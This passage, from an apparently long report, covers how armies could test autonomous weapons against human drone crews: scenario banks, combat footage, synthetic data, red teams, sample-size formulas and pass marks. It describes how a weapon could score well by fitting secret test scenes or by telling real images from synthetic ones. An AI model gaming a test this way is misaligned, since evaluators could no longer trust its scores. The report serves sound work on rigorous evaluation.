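| Type of object | Tank | Combine harvester |
| Clutter | Empty field | Wrecks and farm machines |
| Weather | Clear | Fog |
| Sensor quality | Clean camera | Mud on the lens |
| Civilians | None for miles | A family picking potatoes nearby |
| Behaviour | Crew driving towards the front | Crew climbing out with raised hands |
| Background report | Correct | Two hours out of date |

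DARPA's 2024 call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, includes many similar conditions, such as clutter, weather, lists of sites that nobody may strike, and changes to the rules of engagement. DARPA expected the final list to have more than 100 conditions.

Nobody can test every combination of 100 conditions, because even with only two versions of each there would be more than 10^30 combinations. Software testers often cover every pair of conditions instead. Ten conditions with two versions each make 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen scenes can include every possible pair, such as fog with civilians nearby and fog without them. Six scenes are far too few to measure an error rate, and they could miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. The method mainly helps testers decide which kinds of scene to include,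 and they then need many different examples of each kind.

DARPA's call for proposals also set goals for the benchmark itself. By the end of the second phase, it should correctly assess 95% of the scenarios it is meant to cover, and give the same result 95% of the time when a scenario changes only slightly. Coverage is measured against a list that people wrote, so missing a condition nobody thought of doesn't lower the figure.

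People who know the area can add to the list. An Afghan farmer could have told testers that women there cut grass with sickles and carry it in their headscarves.

### Ordinary scenes and rare dangerous ones

Testers need two groups of scenes: one picked at random from what the weapon will probably encounter, which will mostly show ordinary days, and one in which rare, dangerous situations are common. With only the random group, they would learn almost nothing about the cases that worry critics most. If a crew surrenders in one encounter out of 1,000, for example, 2,000 random scenes will contain about two surrenders.

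Conn and colleagues ask whether a recognition system can tell that someone is wounded or surrendering, and whether it can assess what surrounds that person. They also point out that data that are too coarse limit a test, while more detailed data take more time and money. Test data that label everyone as either "soldier" or "civilian" can't show how a weapon treats wounded soldiers.

Testers should score ordinary and dangerous scenes separately. Suppose a weapon makes false attacks in 1% of ordinary scenes without a valid target and in 30% of surrenders. If the bank contains equal numbers of each, the average is 15.5%, which greatly exaggerates how often the weapon would make false attacks in war. If testers weight the surrenders by their real frequency of one in 1,000, the average is about 1.03%, which hides the 30% rate in surrenders.

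### When the right decision is to hold fire or wait

A weapon that searches farmland will mostly find things it must not attack. The test therefore needs many scenes with no valid target, and neither the crew nor the developers should know the proportion. In some scenes nothing should happen for several minutes, because people's attention wanders during a long search.

Testers can also build pairs of scenes that differ by one fact, such as a tank beside an empty playground and the same tank beside a playground full of children. A machine that makes the same choice in both has not responded to the children, whatever its average score.

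To test whether the weapon waits when it should, testers need scenes that change over time, not photographs. For example, a bus might be passing a tank and need 30 seconds to get clear. Firing immediately counts as a false attack, firing after the bus has gone counts as correct, and letting the tank drive away counts as a missed target.

In another scene, the front of a vehicle sticks out from behind a barn, but not enough is visible to identify it. Ten seconds later it rolls into view. The vehicle should sometimes be a tank and sometimes a harvester, or participants will learn what to expect. Someone who fires before the vehicle can be identified and hits a tank chose a valid target only by luck, so reviewers should mark that decision as unreasonable.

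### Combat footage

Ukraine has opened wartime data to companies and allies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million frames of battlefield video in which objects are labeled. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports that Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 to use the platform, and that Ukraine had announced a similar data partnership with Germany in April.

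There is much more raw footage. DW reports that a Ukrainian portal gives allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone video. Others are building their own collections. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. The Russian state outlet Sputnik says in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) that more than 40 organisations have joined a data platform run by Russia's defence ministry.

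This footage is useful to testers mainly because it shows war as it looks now. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* explains that Russian crews often add cages, improvised armour or camouflage to their vehicles, so software that learned from older pictures may not recognise a tank. Tests that use only unmodified, uncamouflaged tanks would not reveal this problem.

But the labelled frames were chosen to train military software. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would be only about 56 hours of video. The ministry says they cover tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. It doesn't mention civilians, cars or ambulances. Some may well appear in the frames, but a test of false attacks needs thousands of reliably labelled examples.

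The footage also comes from where the fighting was. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes videos of attacks on soldiers and vehicles, including a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone. If a drone crew decided that a van was civilian and flew on, there may be no labelled frame of the van. The footage would then leave out correct decisions to hold fire, as casualty records do.

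Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, expect bias in military AI to be more complex and subtle than policy debates suggest. For example, if most civilians had fled before the drones arrived, nearly every man in the footage would be a fighter. Software that learned from it might treat being a man as a sign of being a fighter. A test built from the same footage wouldn't reveal the problem, because treating men as fighters would nearly always give the right answer.

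It is also hard to establish the truth about recorded combat. An analyst can usually label a tank correctly but can't see who is inside a closed van. The Ukrainian ministry reports that software trained on its data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. To calculate that share, someone has to know how many targets there were, which in combat usually means how many somebody noticed then or discovered later. A hidden launcher that nobody ever found would not lower the 70%. (The ministry gives no rate of false alarms.)

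A recording doesn't change in response to the weapon's decisions. If the weapon would have flown closer for a better look, the video still shows only what the original drone filmed. Recordings are therefore better for testing recognition than for testing whether a weapon waits when it should.

### Staged trials

On a test range, testers know what each object is because they put it there. They can park a real ambulance behind a barn, run the scene for both the crew and the machine, and let each move closer or wait. CNAS (2024) recommends testing military AI under conditions as close as possible to those of its intended use. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* argues that real-world testing of self-driving cars exposed hidden ways of failing, and that relying only on simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights in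 weapons. It urges governments to pay for physical test ranges.

Tests on a range have their own biases. The "enemy" vehicles may be a few old ones that the army owns, and the civilians are actors who know that nobody will shoot them. Testers can't recreate real wounds, a crowd in real panic or a town after months of shelling. They also can't stage many scenes. If each takes an hour to set up and run, 1,000 scenes would take 125 eight-hour days.

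CEPA describes a programme called "Test in Ukraine", which lets foreign developers try drones and AI in conditions close to combat and get direct feedback from soldiers at the front. Such trials can show whether a camera works in smoke or a drone keeps flying under jamming. But testers have less control the closer a trial is to real combat, and they can't safely use these trials to find out how often a weapon attacks civilians.

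### Simulators and synthetic images

A simulator can produce more simulated surrenders in an afternoon than a test range could stage in a year. Synthetic data are data that a computer generates to resemble real data, such as pictures of a tank from angles that nobody photographed. According to Mantellassi's UNIDIR seminar report, *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security* (2024), armed forces use synthetic data to fill gaps in their data and to test AI systems safely in simulated operations, including simulated enemy attacks on those systems.

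In a simulation, testers know exactly what is there because the program placed every object, but the simulation may not resemble the world. Mantellassi warns that synthetic data can repeat the biases of the data they come from. If the source pictures contain few women, a generator that imitates them may produce few women too. Simulated surrenders also look the way their designers imagine them, so a machine trained on them could fail to recognise a real one.

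DARPA conceded in its call for proposals that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors record. It accepted this because ASIMOV concerns how weapons reason about ethically difficult situations, not how well they recognise objects. An army that wants to know how often a weapon attacks the wrong thing can't easily separate reasoning from recognition, because a weapon that mistakes a raised hand for a rifle will reason from a false premise.

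Test results can be misleading even when synthetic images look realistic. ADS's *Thales and Faculty evaluate synthetic data assurance for Defence AI* (2026) summarises a paper in which the two defence AI companies warn that "looks realistic" is not a reliable reason to trust synthetic data. A model may do well in controlled tests and behave differently once an army uses it. Thales (2026) adds that current checks on such data are inconsistent and often lack statistical rigour. The risk is real, though both companies have a commercial interest in better checks.

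techUK (2026), a trade association, highlights one of the paper's findings. When developers mix real and synthetic pictures, a model may learn to tell the two apart as strongly as it learns to tell one type of object from another. This could ruin a test. If all the tanks in the bank came from real footage and all the surrenders from a simulator, a machine could get a perfect score by attacking whatever looked real. Each kind of scene should therefore come from more than one source.

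Synthetic scenes can also favour the machine over the crew. If the machine trained on images from the same simulator, the test scenes will resemble its training data but look unfamiliar to a gunner who has spent years looking through a real thermal sight. If possible, the test should use a different simulator from the one that produced the training data.

Testers can check a simulator by copying scenes from a range into it. They should compare the results scene by scene, because equal error totals can hide different errors. If the machine makes four errors in 100 scenes on the range and four in the simulated copies, but the errors are in eight different scenes, the simulator has not predicted any of the failures on the range. DARPA planned a similar check for ASIMOV's second phase, in which a government team would collect field data to calibrate the simulations.

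| Source | What testers know about the truth | Main bias | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat footage | What analysts could see or learn later | Cameras followed the fighting | A scene that responds to decisions |
| Staged trials | What they arranged | Actors, tidy ranges and few vehicles | Real wounds and panic, or thousands of scenes |
| Simulators and synthetic images | Everything inside the simulation | Designers' assumptions and gaps in source data | Everything a real sensor would record |

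No single source of test data is good enough. A sensible plan is to search for failures among thousands of simulated scenes and restage the most worrying ones on a range. Recent combat footage can then show whether the vehicles and surroundings in the simulation and on the range are out of date.

### Keeping the scenes secret

If developers know the exact test scenes, they can adjust a weapon, even without meaning to cheat, until it handles those scenes well but is no better at anything else. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. As its developers kept tuning it to do well there, it could get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them.

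Old footage creates a similar problem, because the weapon may have been trained on it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* shows that many developers already train models on that country's combat data, and British and German companies are joining them. A tester who builds a bank of scenes from well-known Ukrainian videos may therefore include some of the weapon's training data. Suppose 300 of 1,000 scenes were in that data, and the weapon makes false attacks in 1% of those and 10% of the rest. Its measured rate will be 7.3%, although its rate on new scenes is 10%. The developer may not know about the overlap if it started with a model that another company had trained.

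Test footage can be too similar to the training data even if no clip appears in both. Frames from one drone flight show the same field, the same light and often the same tank. If testers divide a collection at random, frames a second apart can end up in both the training data and the test. They should put all the footage from each flight, and preferably from each place, in only one of the two.

An army deciding whether to approve a weapon needs test data separate from the data used to develop it. Ukraine's rules for sharing data could help provide this. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that British companies must work inside a secure system and can't download the dataset, and that Ukraine delays releasing the data to protect its troops. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence could therefore record who has used which footage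 and reserve some of the newest for tests. At present, the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* says that companies can train, test and validate their models in the same place, which is convenient for development but doesn't keep the test data separate.

Test scenes become less reliable with repeated use, even if they are kept secret. A developer who submits 50 versions of a weapon and sees each score can keep whichever changes raised it, and so gradually fit the weapon to scenes the developer has never seen. Testers should limit the number of attempts, report total scores without revealing which scenes the weapon got wrong, and regularly replace part of the bank of scenes. The standing trials that an army repeats after every update are especially prone to this problem, so they need some new scenes each time.

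Developers should know what kinds of situation the test covers, because the army wants them to prepare for conditions such as surrender and fog. Testers can publish the list of conditions and a few sample scenes and keep the rest secret. They can then stage new scenes of the same kinds and equal difficulty. If a weapon scores much better on the old scenes than on the new ones, it has probably learned those particular scenes.

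### An enemy who adapts

Fog doesn't study a weapon and look for its weaknesses, but an enemy does. Afina and Mannsperger (2026), in *Benchmark II*, a UNIDIR report on a conference, distinguish three kinds of test:

- Reliability testing checks whether a system performs as its makers claim.
- Robustness testing checks whether it still performs acceptably when its inputs differ from its training data.
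- Security testing checks whether it resists people who deliberately try to exploit it.

These tests need different methods and experts, and a weapon that passes one may still fail another. For example, it could recognise tanks in every kind of weather but be easy for an enemy to fool.

The bank should therefore include camouflage, decoys and fighters who pretend to be civilians. Conn and colleagues expect people to change how they look and behave in response to weapons that recognise them. The law allows armies to hide their tanks and build dummy ones, but it forbids fighters from killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be civilians, which lawyers call perfidy.

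Disguised fighters make testing hard because a weapon can get better at finding them by becoming more willing to attack civilians. Suppose a weapon misses most of the disguised fighters in one round, then finds 80% of them in the next after engineers adjust it. If the second round contains no real civilians, the weapon will seem to have improved even if it would now also attack more civilians. Every scene with a disguised fighter therefore needs a counterpart with a real civilian who looks and acts much the same. In some pairs, nobody could tell the fighter from the civilian with the information available, and the weapon should hold fire in both scenes.

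Testers need to count attacks on decoys separately. A missile that hits a plywood tank in an empty field is wasted, but it kills nobody. If testers counted it together with attacks on ambulances, a weapon that was easily fooled by decoys might look as dangerous to civilians as one that attacked ambulances. An attack on a decoy beside an occupied house is different, because it could kill the people inside.

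The people who play the enemy, usually called a red team, should be independent of the developer and have time to adapt. In the first round, they might know only what an enemy would know before meeting the weapon. They would then study what it attacked and ignored, and change their approach for the next round. If the missed-target rate rises from 8% to 15% to 40% over three rounds, the army can see how quickly the weapon might become less useful in war, which it couldn't learn from the first round alone. The false-attack rate matters at least as much, because an enemy can raise that too by hiding among civilians.

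The human crew should face the same red team. A gunner fooled by one dummy tank will probably look harder at the next, while a weapon with fixed software can be fooled the same way repeatedly. But engineers can update the weapon between rounds, as they would in war. Testers should let the crew and the weapon adapt at a realistic speed, then test the updated weapon on new civilian scenes too.

Afina and Mannsperger point out that an enemy's aim may be to make commanders doubt the system's output and slow their decisions. An attack can do this without defeating the weapon completely. A red team could therefore also measure how long operators take to stop trusting a weapon, and whether they are right to stop.

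If a red team finds no weaknesses, an enemy might still find some, because the team has only weeks and a limited budget, while the enemy may have years and far more at stake. Any weaknesses the team does find should stay secret, for the same reason as the test scenes.

### From the test to the war

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of an autonomous weapon's false-attack rate in testing with its record in war. Evidence from related software, such as Maven's trouble outside deserts, is discouraging. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this problem "brittleness", meaning that performance falls rapidly outside the conditions of the training data, sometimes because of changes a person would consider irrelevant.

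A small gap in the bank can make the test greatly underestimate how often the weapon will attack civilians. Suppose 95% of its encounters with civilians resemble scenes in the bank, and it makes false attacks in 2% of them. The other 5% involve something the testers never thought of, and it makes false attacks in 40% of those. Its overall rate in war will be 3.9%, nearly double its test score, and more than half of its false attacks will come from situations the test left out. Nobody will know before the war how common these situations are or how often the weapon makes false attacks in them.

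Testers can estimate how badly a weapon handles surprises by leaving several kinds of scene, such as a flooded field or a village festival, off the list they give developers and seeing how far the score drops. A weapon that stops and refers the decision to an operator in an unfamiliar scene is safer than one that guesses. The crew should face the same surprises, since people also make mistakes in strange situations. These trials can't cover surprises that the testers didn't imagine, but a weapon that fails most of the trials will probably handle those surprises badly too.

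### One fault in many weapons

Soldiers differ from one another, while copies of a weapon with the same software can all make the same mistake. Suppose 500 crews each encounter one civilian vehicle and have a 2% chance of attacking it. If their errors are unrelated, they will make about 10 false attacks and almost never more than 25.

Suppose 500 identical weapons attack a civilian vehicle only if it has a certain kind of roof rack, found on 2% of the country's vehicles. Their average rate of attacking civilian vehicles is also 2%. But if the buses evacuating a town all have that roof rack, the weapons may attack every bus they encounter.

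Testers should look for patterns in the errors. Twenty false attacks on 20 different kinds of vehicle and 20 on the same kind of bus give the same false-attack rate, but the attacks on the bus suggest that the weapon could cause a massacre. An army might refuse to approve the weapon until engineers had fixed that fault, even if the weapon's overall false-attack rate was lower than the human crew's. Running the same scenes on 50 copies of the weapon would add little information, because the copies would mostly make the same decisions.

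Soldiers can share faults too. A false report that every vehicle on a road belongs to the enemy may mislead a whole battalion, and poor training may affect an entire army. Software has the advantage that a single correction can reach every copy. But the army needs a way to take every copy out of use after the first serious error, until engineers have found and tested the correction.

### What monitoring could check

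CNAS recommends testing military AI continually, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues call for monitoring after deployment, partly because performance can drift over time. The simplest check is to compare conditions in real missions with those in the test. If smoke appeared in 5% of the test scenes but appears in 40% of real missions, the army should not rely on the average test score, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

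An army could also review a random sample of the weapon's decisions in war, including those to hold fire. Reviewers would first label what was there without knowing what the weapon did. If the test predicted a false-attack rate of 2%, a sample of 200 encounters without a valid target should contain about four false attacks. If reviewers found 15, the army would have good reason to suspend the weapon. It should review human crews in the same way, because otherwise it won't know whether people would have done better.

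Much of the evidence will be missing. Some weapons destroy themselves when they attack, and jamming may stop them from sending back their sensor recordings. The recordings that survive may come mostly from quiet areas with good communications, which would make the weapon look safer than it is.

Reviewers who see only the weapon's own video may also repeat its mistakes, such as taking a farm lorry for a rocket launcher. An army needs other evidence, such as pictures from a different sensor, visits to the site, hospital records, and statements from survivors and relatives. After the strike near Barisha, video of the vehicle could not show whether Barakat was telling the truth, but somebody could have checked his account by asking at the olive press.

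## How many trials, and where to set the pass mark

Suppose an army wants to approve a weapon that attacks armoured vehicles in one district of open farmland, and nowhere else. Trained drone crews do the job now. The testers have an answer key, a scenario bank and the crews, but they still have to decide how many scenes to run and what result the weapon must reach. (The weapon, the crews and their error rates are invented.)

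If the crews would attack in 2% of all possible scenes that contain no valid target, and the weapon in 1%, then in 100 such scenes the crews will make about two false attacks and the weapon about one. Testers can only estimate the true rates from these counts, and luck affects counts this small a lot. In about 39% of tests of this size, the weapon would make at least as many false attacks as the crews, even though its true rate is half theirs.

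### Telling 1% from 2%

Before the test, the testers have to decide how often they are willing to be wrong. They might find a difference between the weapon and the human where there is none, and researchers usually limit the chance of that to 5%, which they call the significance level. They might also miss a real difference. A test with 80% power detects a difference of a given size four times out of five. A two-sided test looks for a difference in either direction, since the weapon could turn out to be better or worse than the human.

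A standard formula then gives the number of trials each side needs:

trials per side = K × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ D²

Here p and q are the two true rates, and K is about 7.85 for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. D is the gap between the true difference and the difference that the testers want to rule out. To show that the weapon and the crews differ at all, the testers must rule out a difference of zero, so D is 0.01 and they need about 2,320 trials a side. Because the formula squares D, halving D roughly quadruples the number of trials. Zarathu, a statistics company, uses an equivalent formula in an online calculator.

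If the results matched the true rates, the weapon would make about 23 false attacks and the crews about 46. Testers should report each rate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time. The interval would be about 0.6% to 1.4% for the weapon and 1.4% to 2.6% for the crews.

None of the 2,320 scenes contains a valid target, so they can't be used to measure how often either side misses one. If the weapon and the crews both miss 10% of valid targets, the test needs about 1,240 more scenes per side, all with valid targets, to show that the weapon's miss rate is at most three percentage points higher than the crews'.

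The testers should fix the number of trials in advance and not stop as soon as the weapon is ahead. If they check the results ten times and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of finding a difference that isn't there rises from 5% to about 19%.

People who test language models often skip this arithmetic. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing such models, notes that repeating a test on one model can change its score by more than the published difference between two rival models.

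### Giving both sides the same scenes

Giving the weapon and the crews the same scenes ensures that neither side gets harder ones by chance. The testers then look only at the scenes where one side made a false attack and the other didn't.

Suppose that half of the weapon's false attacks happen in scenes where the crew also makes one. Both then make false attacks in 0.5% of scenes, the weapon alone in another 0.5%, and the crew alone in 1.5%. The test would need about 1,570 scenes, a third fewer than before.

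*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, recommends this method, called paired analysis, for comparing language models. It describes the gain as "free", because the same questions are usually hard for both models. An army can't assume that the same scenes will be hard for a weapon and a crew. If the weapon makes mistakes that no human would, as Noel Sharkey warns, the two will rarely err in the same scenes, and pairing will save almost no trials. A small pilot test would give the army some idea of how often their errors overlap.

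### Variants of one situation

The numbers so far apply only if trials are independent, meaning that a mistake in one scene doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. Simulators make it easy to produce trials that aren't independent. Suppose the testers design 20 situations, such as a combine harvester leaving a barn, and the simulator makes 300 variants of each by changing the light, the viewing angle and the colours. They now have 6,000 trials, but a weapon that mistakes the harvester for a tank in one variant will probably do so in many others.

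The correlation within a situation measures how alike the results are. At 0, two variants of a situation are no more alike than any two scenes. At 1, a weapon that gets one variant wrong gets them all wrong. If each situation has m variants and the correlation is r, then

effective trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With 300 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the testers divide 6,000 by 150.5 and get about 40. The 6,000 trials are therefore worth about 40 independent ones, which is far too few to tell 1% from 2%. More variants wouldn't help, because at this correlation 20 situations can never be worth more than 40 independent trials. If the testers instead made six variants of each of 1,000 situations, the same 6,000 trials would be worth about 1,710. (DASH-2, with its thousands of solutions to about 20 problems, had the same weakness.)

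This can matter a lot in tests of language models. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a score, tripled once he accounted for the questions being grouped by passage. About a ninth as many independent questions would give the same uncertainty.

Nobody knows the correlation before the test, but testers can allow for it afterwards. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes tests that put each question to a model in several wordings. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of questions, keeping all the wordings of each question together. Weapons testers could resample whole situations in the same way.

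Judgments by the same crew are correlated too, because some crews are readier to fire than others. If ten crews each judged 232 scenes, and the correlation within a crew was only 0.02, their 2,320 trials would give about as much information as 410 independent trials. If 116 crews judged 20 scenes each, the same number of trials would give as much information as about 1,680 independent ones, so it is better to test many crews briefly than a few crews for weeks.

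*A Calibrated Instrument* also includes a check that would suit a weapons test. The researchers ran their comparison on two samples from the same model, where they knew there was no real difference. Weapons testers could randomly split the crews into two halves and compare them as if one half were the weapon. If the method often found a significant difference between the halves, it would be producing too many false positives, since the halves differ only by chance.

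### When valid targets are rare

Suppose the crews attack 90% of valid targets and wrongly attack in 2% of other cases. The proportion of their attacks that are wrong depends on the mix of valid targets and other cases in the district.

| Among 1,000 objects | 20 valid targets | 500 valid targets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attacks | 18 | 450 |
| False attacks | About 20 | 10 |
| Share of attacks that are wrong | About half | About 2% |

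The crews are equally skilled in both columns, but in the first they have 980 chances to make a false attack and only 20 to make a correct one.

The share of attacks that are wrong rises as valid targets are destroyed. If the army sent the crews back to look for the two tanks they had missed, they would probably make about 19 more false attacks to destroy one or both. About nine in ten of their attacks would be wrong. A weapon with the same error rates would do the same, but faster, so an approval might require it to stop searching once few targets are left.

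Accuracy is especially misleading when targets are rare. With 20 valid targets among 1,000 objects, the crews are right 97.8% of the time, while a weapon that never fired would be right 98%. The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing AI-enabled systems, gives a more extreme example, in which a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

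The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test plans to include accuracy, precision and recall. For a weapon, precision is the share of its attacks that hit valid targets, and recall is the share of valid targets that it attacks. The manual leaves the required values to each programme.

Precision is a poor pass mark on its own, although it matters to people who live in the district. A developer could raise precision from about 48% to about 98% by testing the same weapon among 500 tanks instead of 20. The pass mark should therefore apply to the false-attack and missed-target rates. The army can then combine those rates with its best estimate of how many tanks and civilian vehicles are in the district to predict how many attacks will be wrong there.

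### Cautious and eager settings

The weapon gives each object a score for how closely it resembles an armoured vehicle, and attacks if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false attacks but more missed targets. Crews also have a threshold, which depends partly on their orders. In American tank exercises, the commander must positively identify a threat before ordering the crew to fire, according to the U.S. Army's *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery*. The order "weapons free" concerns targets not positively identified as friendly. A crew that could fire on that basis alone would fire at more unknown vehicles.

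The weapon's 1% false-attack rate looks less impressive once the testers try other settings.

| | False attacks | Missed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon, cautious | 1% | 20% |
| Weapon, middle | 2% | 12% |
| Weapon, eager | 4% | 6% |
| Crews, strict orders | 1% | 16% |
| Crews, ordinary orders | 2% | 10% |
| Crews, loose orders | 4% | 5% |

The cautious weapon makes half as many false attacks as crews under ordinary orders, and the manufacturer could truthfully say so. But crews under strict orders also make false attacks in only 1% of cases, and they miss fewer tanks than the weapon does. Whenever the two have the same false-attack rate, the crews are slightly better at telling tanks from other things. The army could halve its false attacks by giving crews strict orders instead of buying the weapon.

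Testers can plot such results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of valid targets attacked at each false-attack rate. If either the weapon's curve or the human's is higher everywhere, that one is better whichever error matters more. If the curves cross, the better one depends on the setting, and the army has to choose that setting.

It can do so by stating how bad each kind of error is. Suppose it counts each missed target as 1 unit of harm and each false attack as 5, then adds up the harm among 1,000 objects.

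| Weapon setting | 20 valid targets | 500 valid targets |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 53 | 125 |
| Middle | 100 | 110 |
| Eager | 197 | 130 |

The cautious setting is best where tanks are rare, and the middle one where they are common. The crews' best totals are 52 and 100 respectively, so they still win in both places, though barely where tanks are rare. A different weight could change which setting is best, and no statistical method can determine the right weight. Whatever the weight, the army would still have to check a target when it feasibly could. The army should publish the weight before the test so that it can't pick one afterwards to make its preferred weapon win.

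Contracts can push a weapon towards the wrong setting before testing starts. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a detector of chemical attacks whose makers earn more if it catches every attack. They then train it with such a heavy penalty for missed attacks that it may give too many false alarms to be usable. A contract that paid only for tanks found could do the same to a weapon, and its false alarms would be attacks on the wrong targets. The guidebook suggests training several versions with different penalties to map the trade-off curve between misses and false alarms. It also warns against ready-made scores such as F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight, because commanders rarely consider them equally important.

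### No worse, clearly better or below a ceiling

The army could require the weapon to be no worse than the crews, to be clearly better, or to stay below a fixed error rate however well the crews perform.

"No worse" needs a margin, because no finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new drug with an old one in what they call a non-inferiority test. They must define in advance how much worse the new treatment can be and still count as no worse, as the software company SAS explains.

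Suppose the army allows a margin of one percentage point, and the weapon, at its middle setting, has the same true false-attack rate as the crews, 2%. The army only wants to rule out that the weapon is more than a point worse, so it can use a one-sided test. At a 5% significance level, K falls to about 6.18, and the formula gives about 2,420 trials each for the weapon and the crews. UC Davis Health gives a medical example with the same significance level and power, in which the old drug works for 82% of patients and the new one may be up to ten points worse. By the same formula, that trial would need about 183 patients per group. The weapon needs 13 times as many trials mainly because its margin is one point instead of ten, and ten points would be far too wide when the crews' rate is 2%.

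Even a one-point margin is generous, since it would allow the weapon a false-attack rate of almost 3%, or about 50% more false attacks than the crews make. Cutting the margin to half a point would raise the requirement to about 9,700 trials a side. If the weapon's true rate at its cautious setting were 1%, only about 460 trials a side would be needed to show that it was no more than a point worse than the crews.

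The army must not take "no significant difference" to mean "no worse". Suppose another weapon's false-attack rate were really 4%, twice the crews'. A test with 200 scenes a side would usually find no significant difference, because eight false attacks by the weapon against four by the crews could easily be luck. If that finding counted as a pass, running a smaller test would make a bad weapon more likely to be approved.

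"Clearly better" is closer to what Cummings wants when she asks for machines "significantly better than humans" against moving targets. But in statistics, a "significant" difference is just one that chance is unlikely to explain. With 300,000 trials a side, the difference between a weapon with a false-attack rate of 1.9% and crews at 2% would probably be significant, but few people would call the weapon clearly better. The army should state how large an improvement it wants. If the true gap is one percentage point, a one-sided test would need about 7,300 trials a side to show that the cautious weapon's false-attack rate is at least half a point lower than the crews'.

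A fixed ceiling doesn't depend on the crews. Suppose the army requires a false-attack rate below 1 in 1,000. If a weapon makes no false attacks in n independent trials, the testers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no false attacks. If the weapon makes one false attack, it takes about 4,740 trials. Corn, who wants more confidence in a machine than in a soldier, might ask for 99% confidence, which would take about 4,600 trials with no false attacks.

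If the 3,000 trials were 150 variants of each of 20 situations, with the same correlation of 0.5, they would again be equivalent to about 40 independent trials. A perfect score would then rule out only rates above about 7%.

A test with a ceiling this low will also fail some very good weapons. A weapon with a true false-attack rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the ceiling, has about a 26% chance of making at least one false attack in 3,000 trials.

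| Pass mark | What the weapon must show | Trials without a valid target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse | At most one point above the crews | 2,420 a side, if both are at 2% | Allows somewhat more false attacks |
| Clearly better | At least half a point below the crews | 7,300 a side, if the rates are 1% and 2% | Rejects a weapon that only matches people |
| Fixed ceiling | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 for the weapon, with no errors | Ignores how well people do |

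The last drawback can lead to deaths. A weapon with a false-attack rate of 0.5% would exceed the ceiling, and the army would keep using crews who made four times as many false attacks. If the ceiling were 3%, the army could approve a weapon that made more false attacks than its crews.

Governments have set fixed limits on failure rates for other weapons. A 1996 treaty restricts anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from a distance or lay in unmarked areas. No more than one in 1,000 may still be active after 120 days, according to an explanation published by INFORLEX, a Polish legal database. The treaty text published by UNMAS, *Amended Protocol II*, requires weapons to "strictly comply" with such limits.

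The American limit on cluster bomblets that fail to explode is a less encouraging example. According to DVIDS's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008), the Pentagon required in 2008 that 99% of bomblets explode on contact by 2018, because those that don't can kill civilians later. The requirement allowed no waivers. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped it and set no new deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*.

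A weapon that stays under an error ceiling in tests may exceed it in war. When the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine, the Pentagon said fewer than 2.35% of their grenades had failed to explode in tests. But the Oman Observer's *Cluster weapons U.S. is Sending Ukraine often fail to detonate* reports that failure rates for these grenades had been seven times higher in combat, which would be about 16%. Comparing the weapon with human crews gives some protection against this problem, because battle conditions usually make people worse too, though not necessarily by as much.

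American law still sets a 1% limit on unexploded ordnance for cluster munitions that the country exports. David Sparrow, Tretiak and colleagues (2014), in *Testing to Ensure Compliance with 1% Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Limitations*, note that the limit applies across the range of environments where the buyer intends to use the munitions. A weapon that failed in mud should not pass just because the testers ran most of the trials on hard ground.

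For the farmland weapon, the best pass mark would probably require it to be no worse than the crews on either kind of error, at the setting the army would use in war, and to stay within fixed limits for the worst mistakes.

### Grave errors and weak spots

Some mistakes are so serious that an army might fail the weapon for making even one, however good its average score. Examples are attacking a clearly marked ambulance or a crew that has climbed out with raised hands.

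The U.S. Army already has a similar rule for tank crews, though it concerns missed targets. Under an older system, a crew could pass an exercise by killing three of four targets quickly enough. Now a crew must kill every target to pass, according to the Army's *Training Circular 3-20.31-120 Gunnery* (2025). A crew that gives commands in the wrong order loses points but no longer fails if it killed its targets fast enough.

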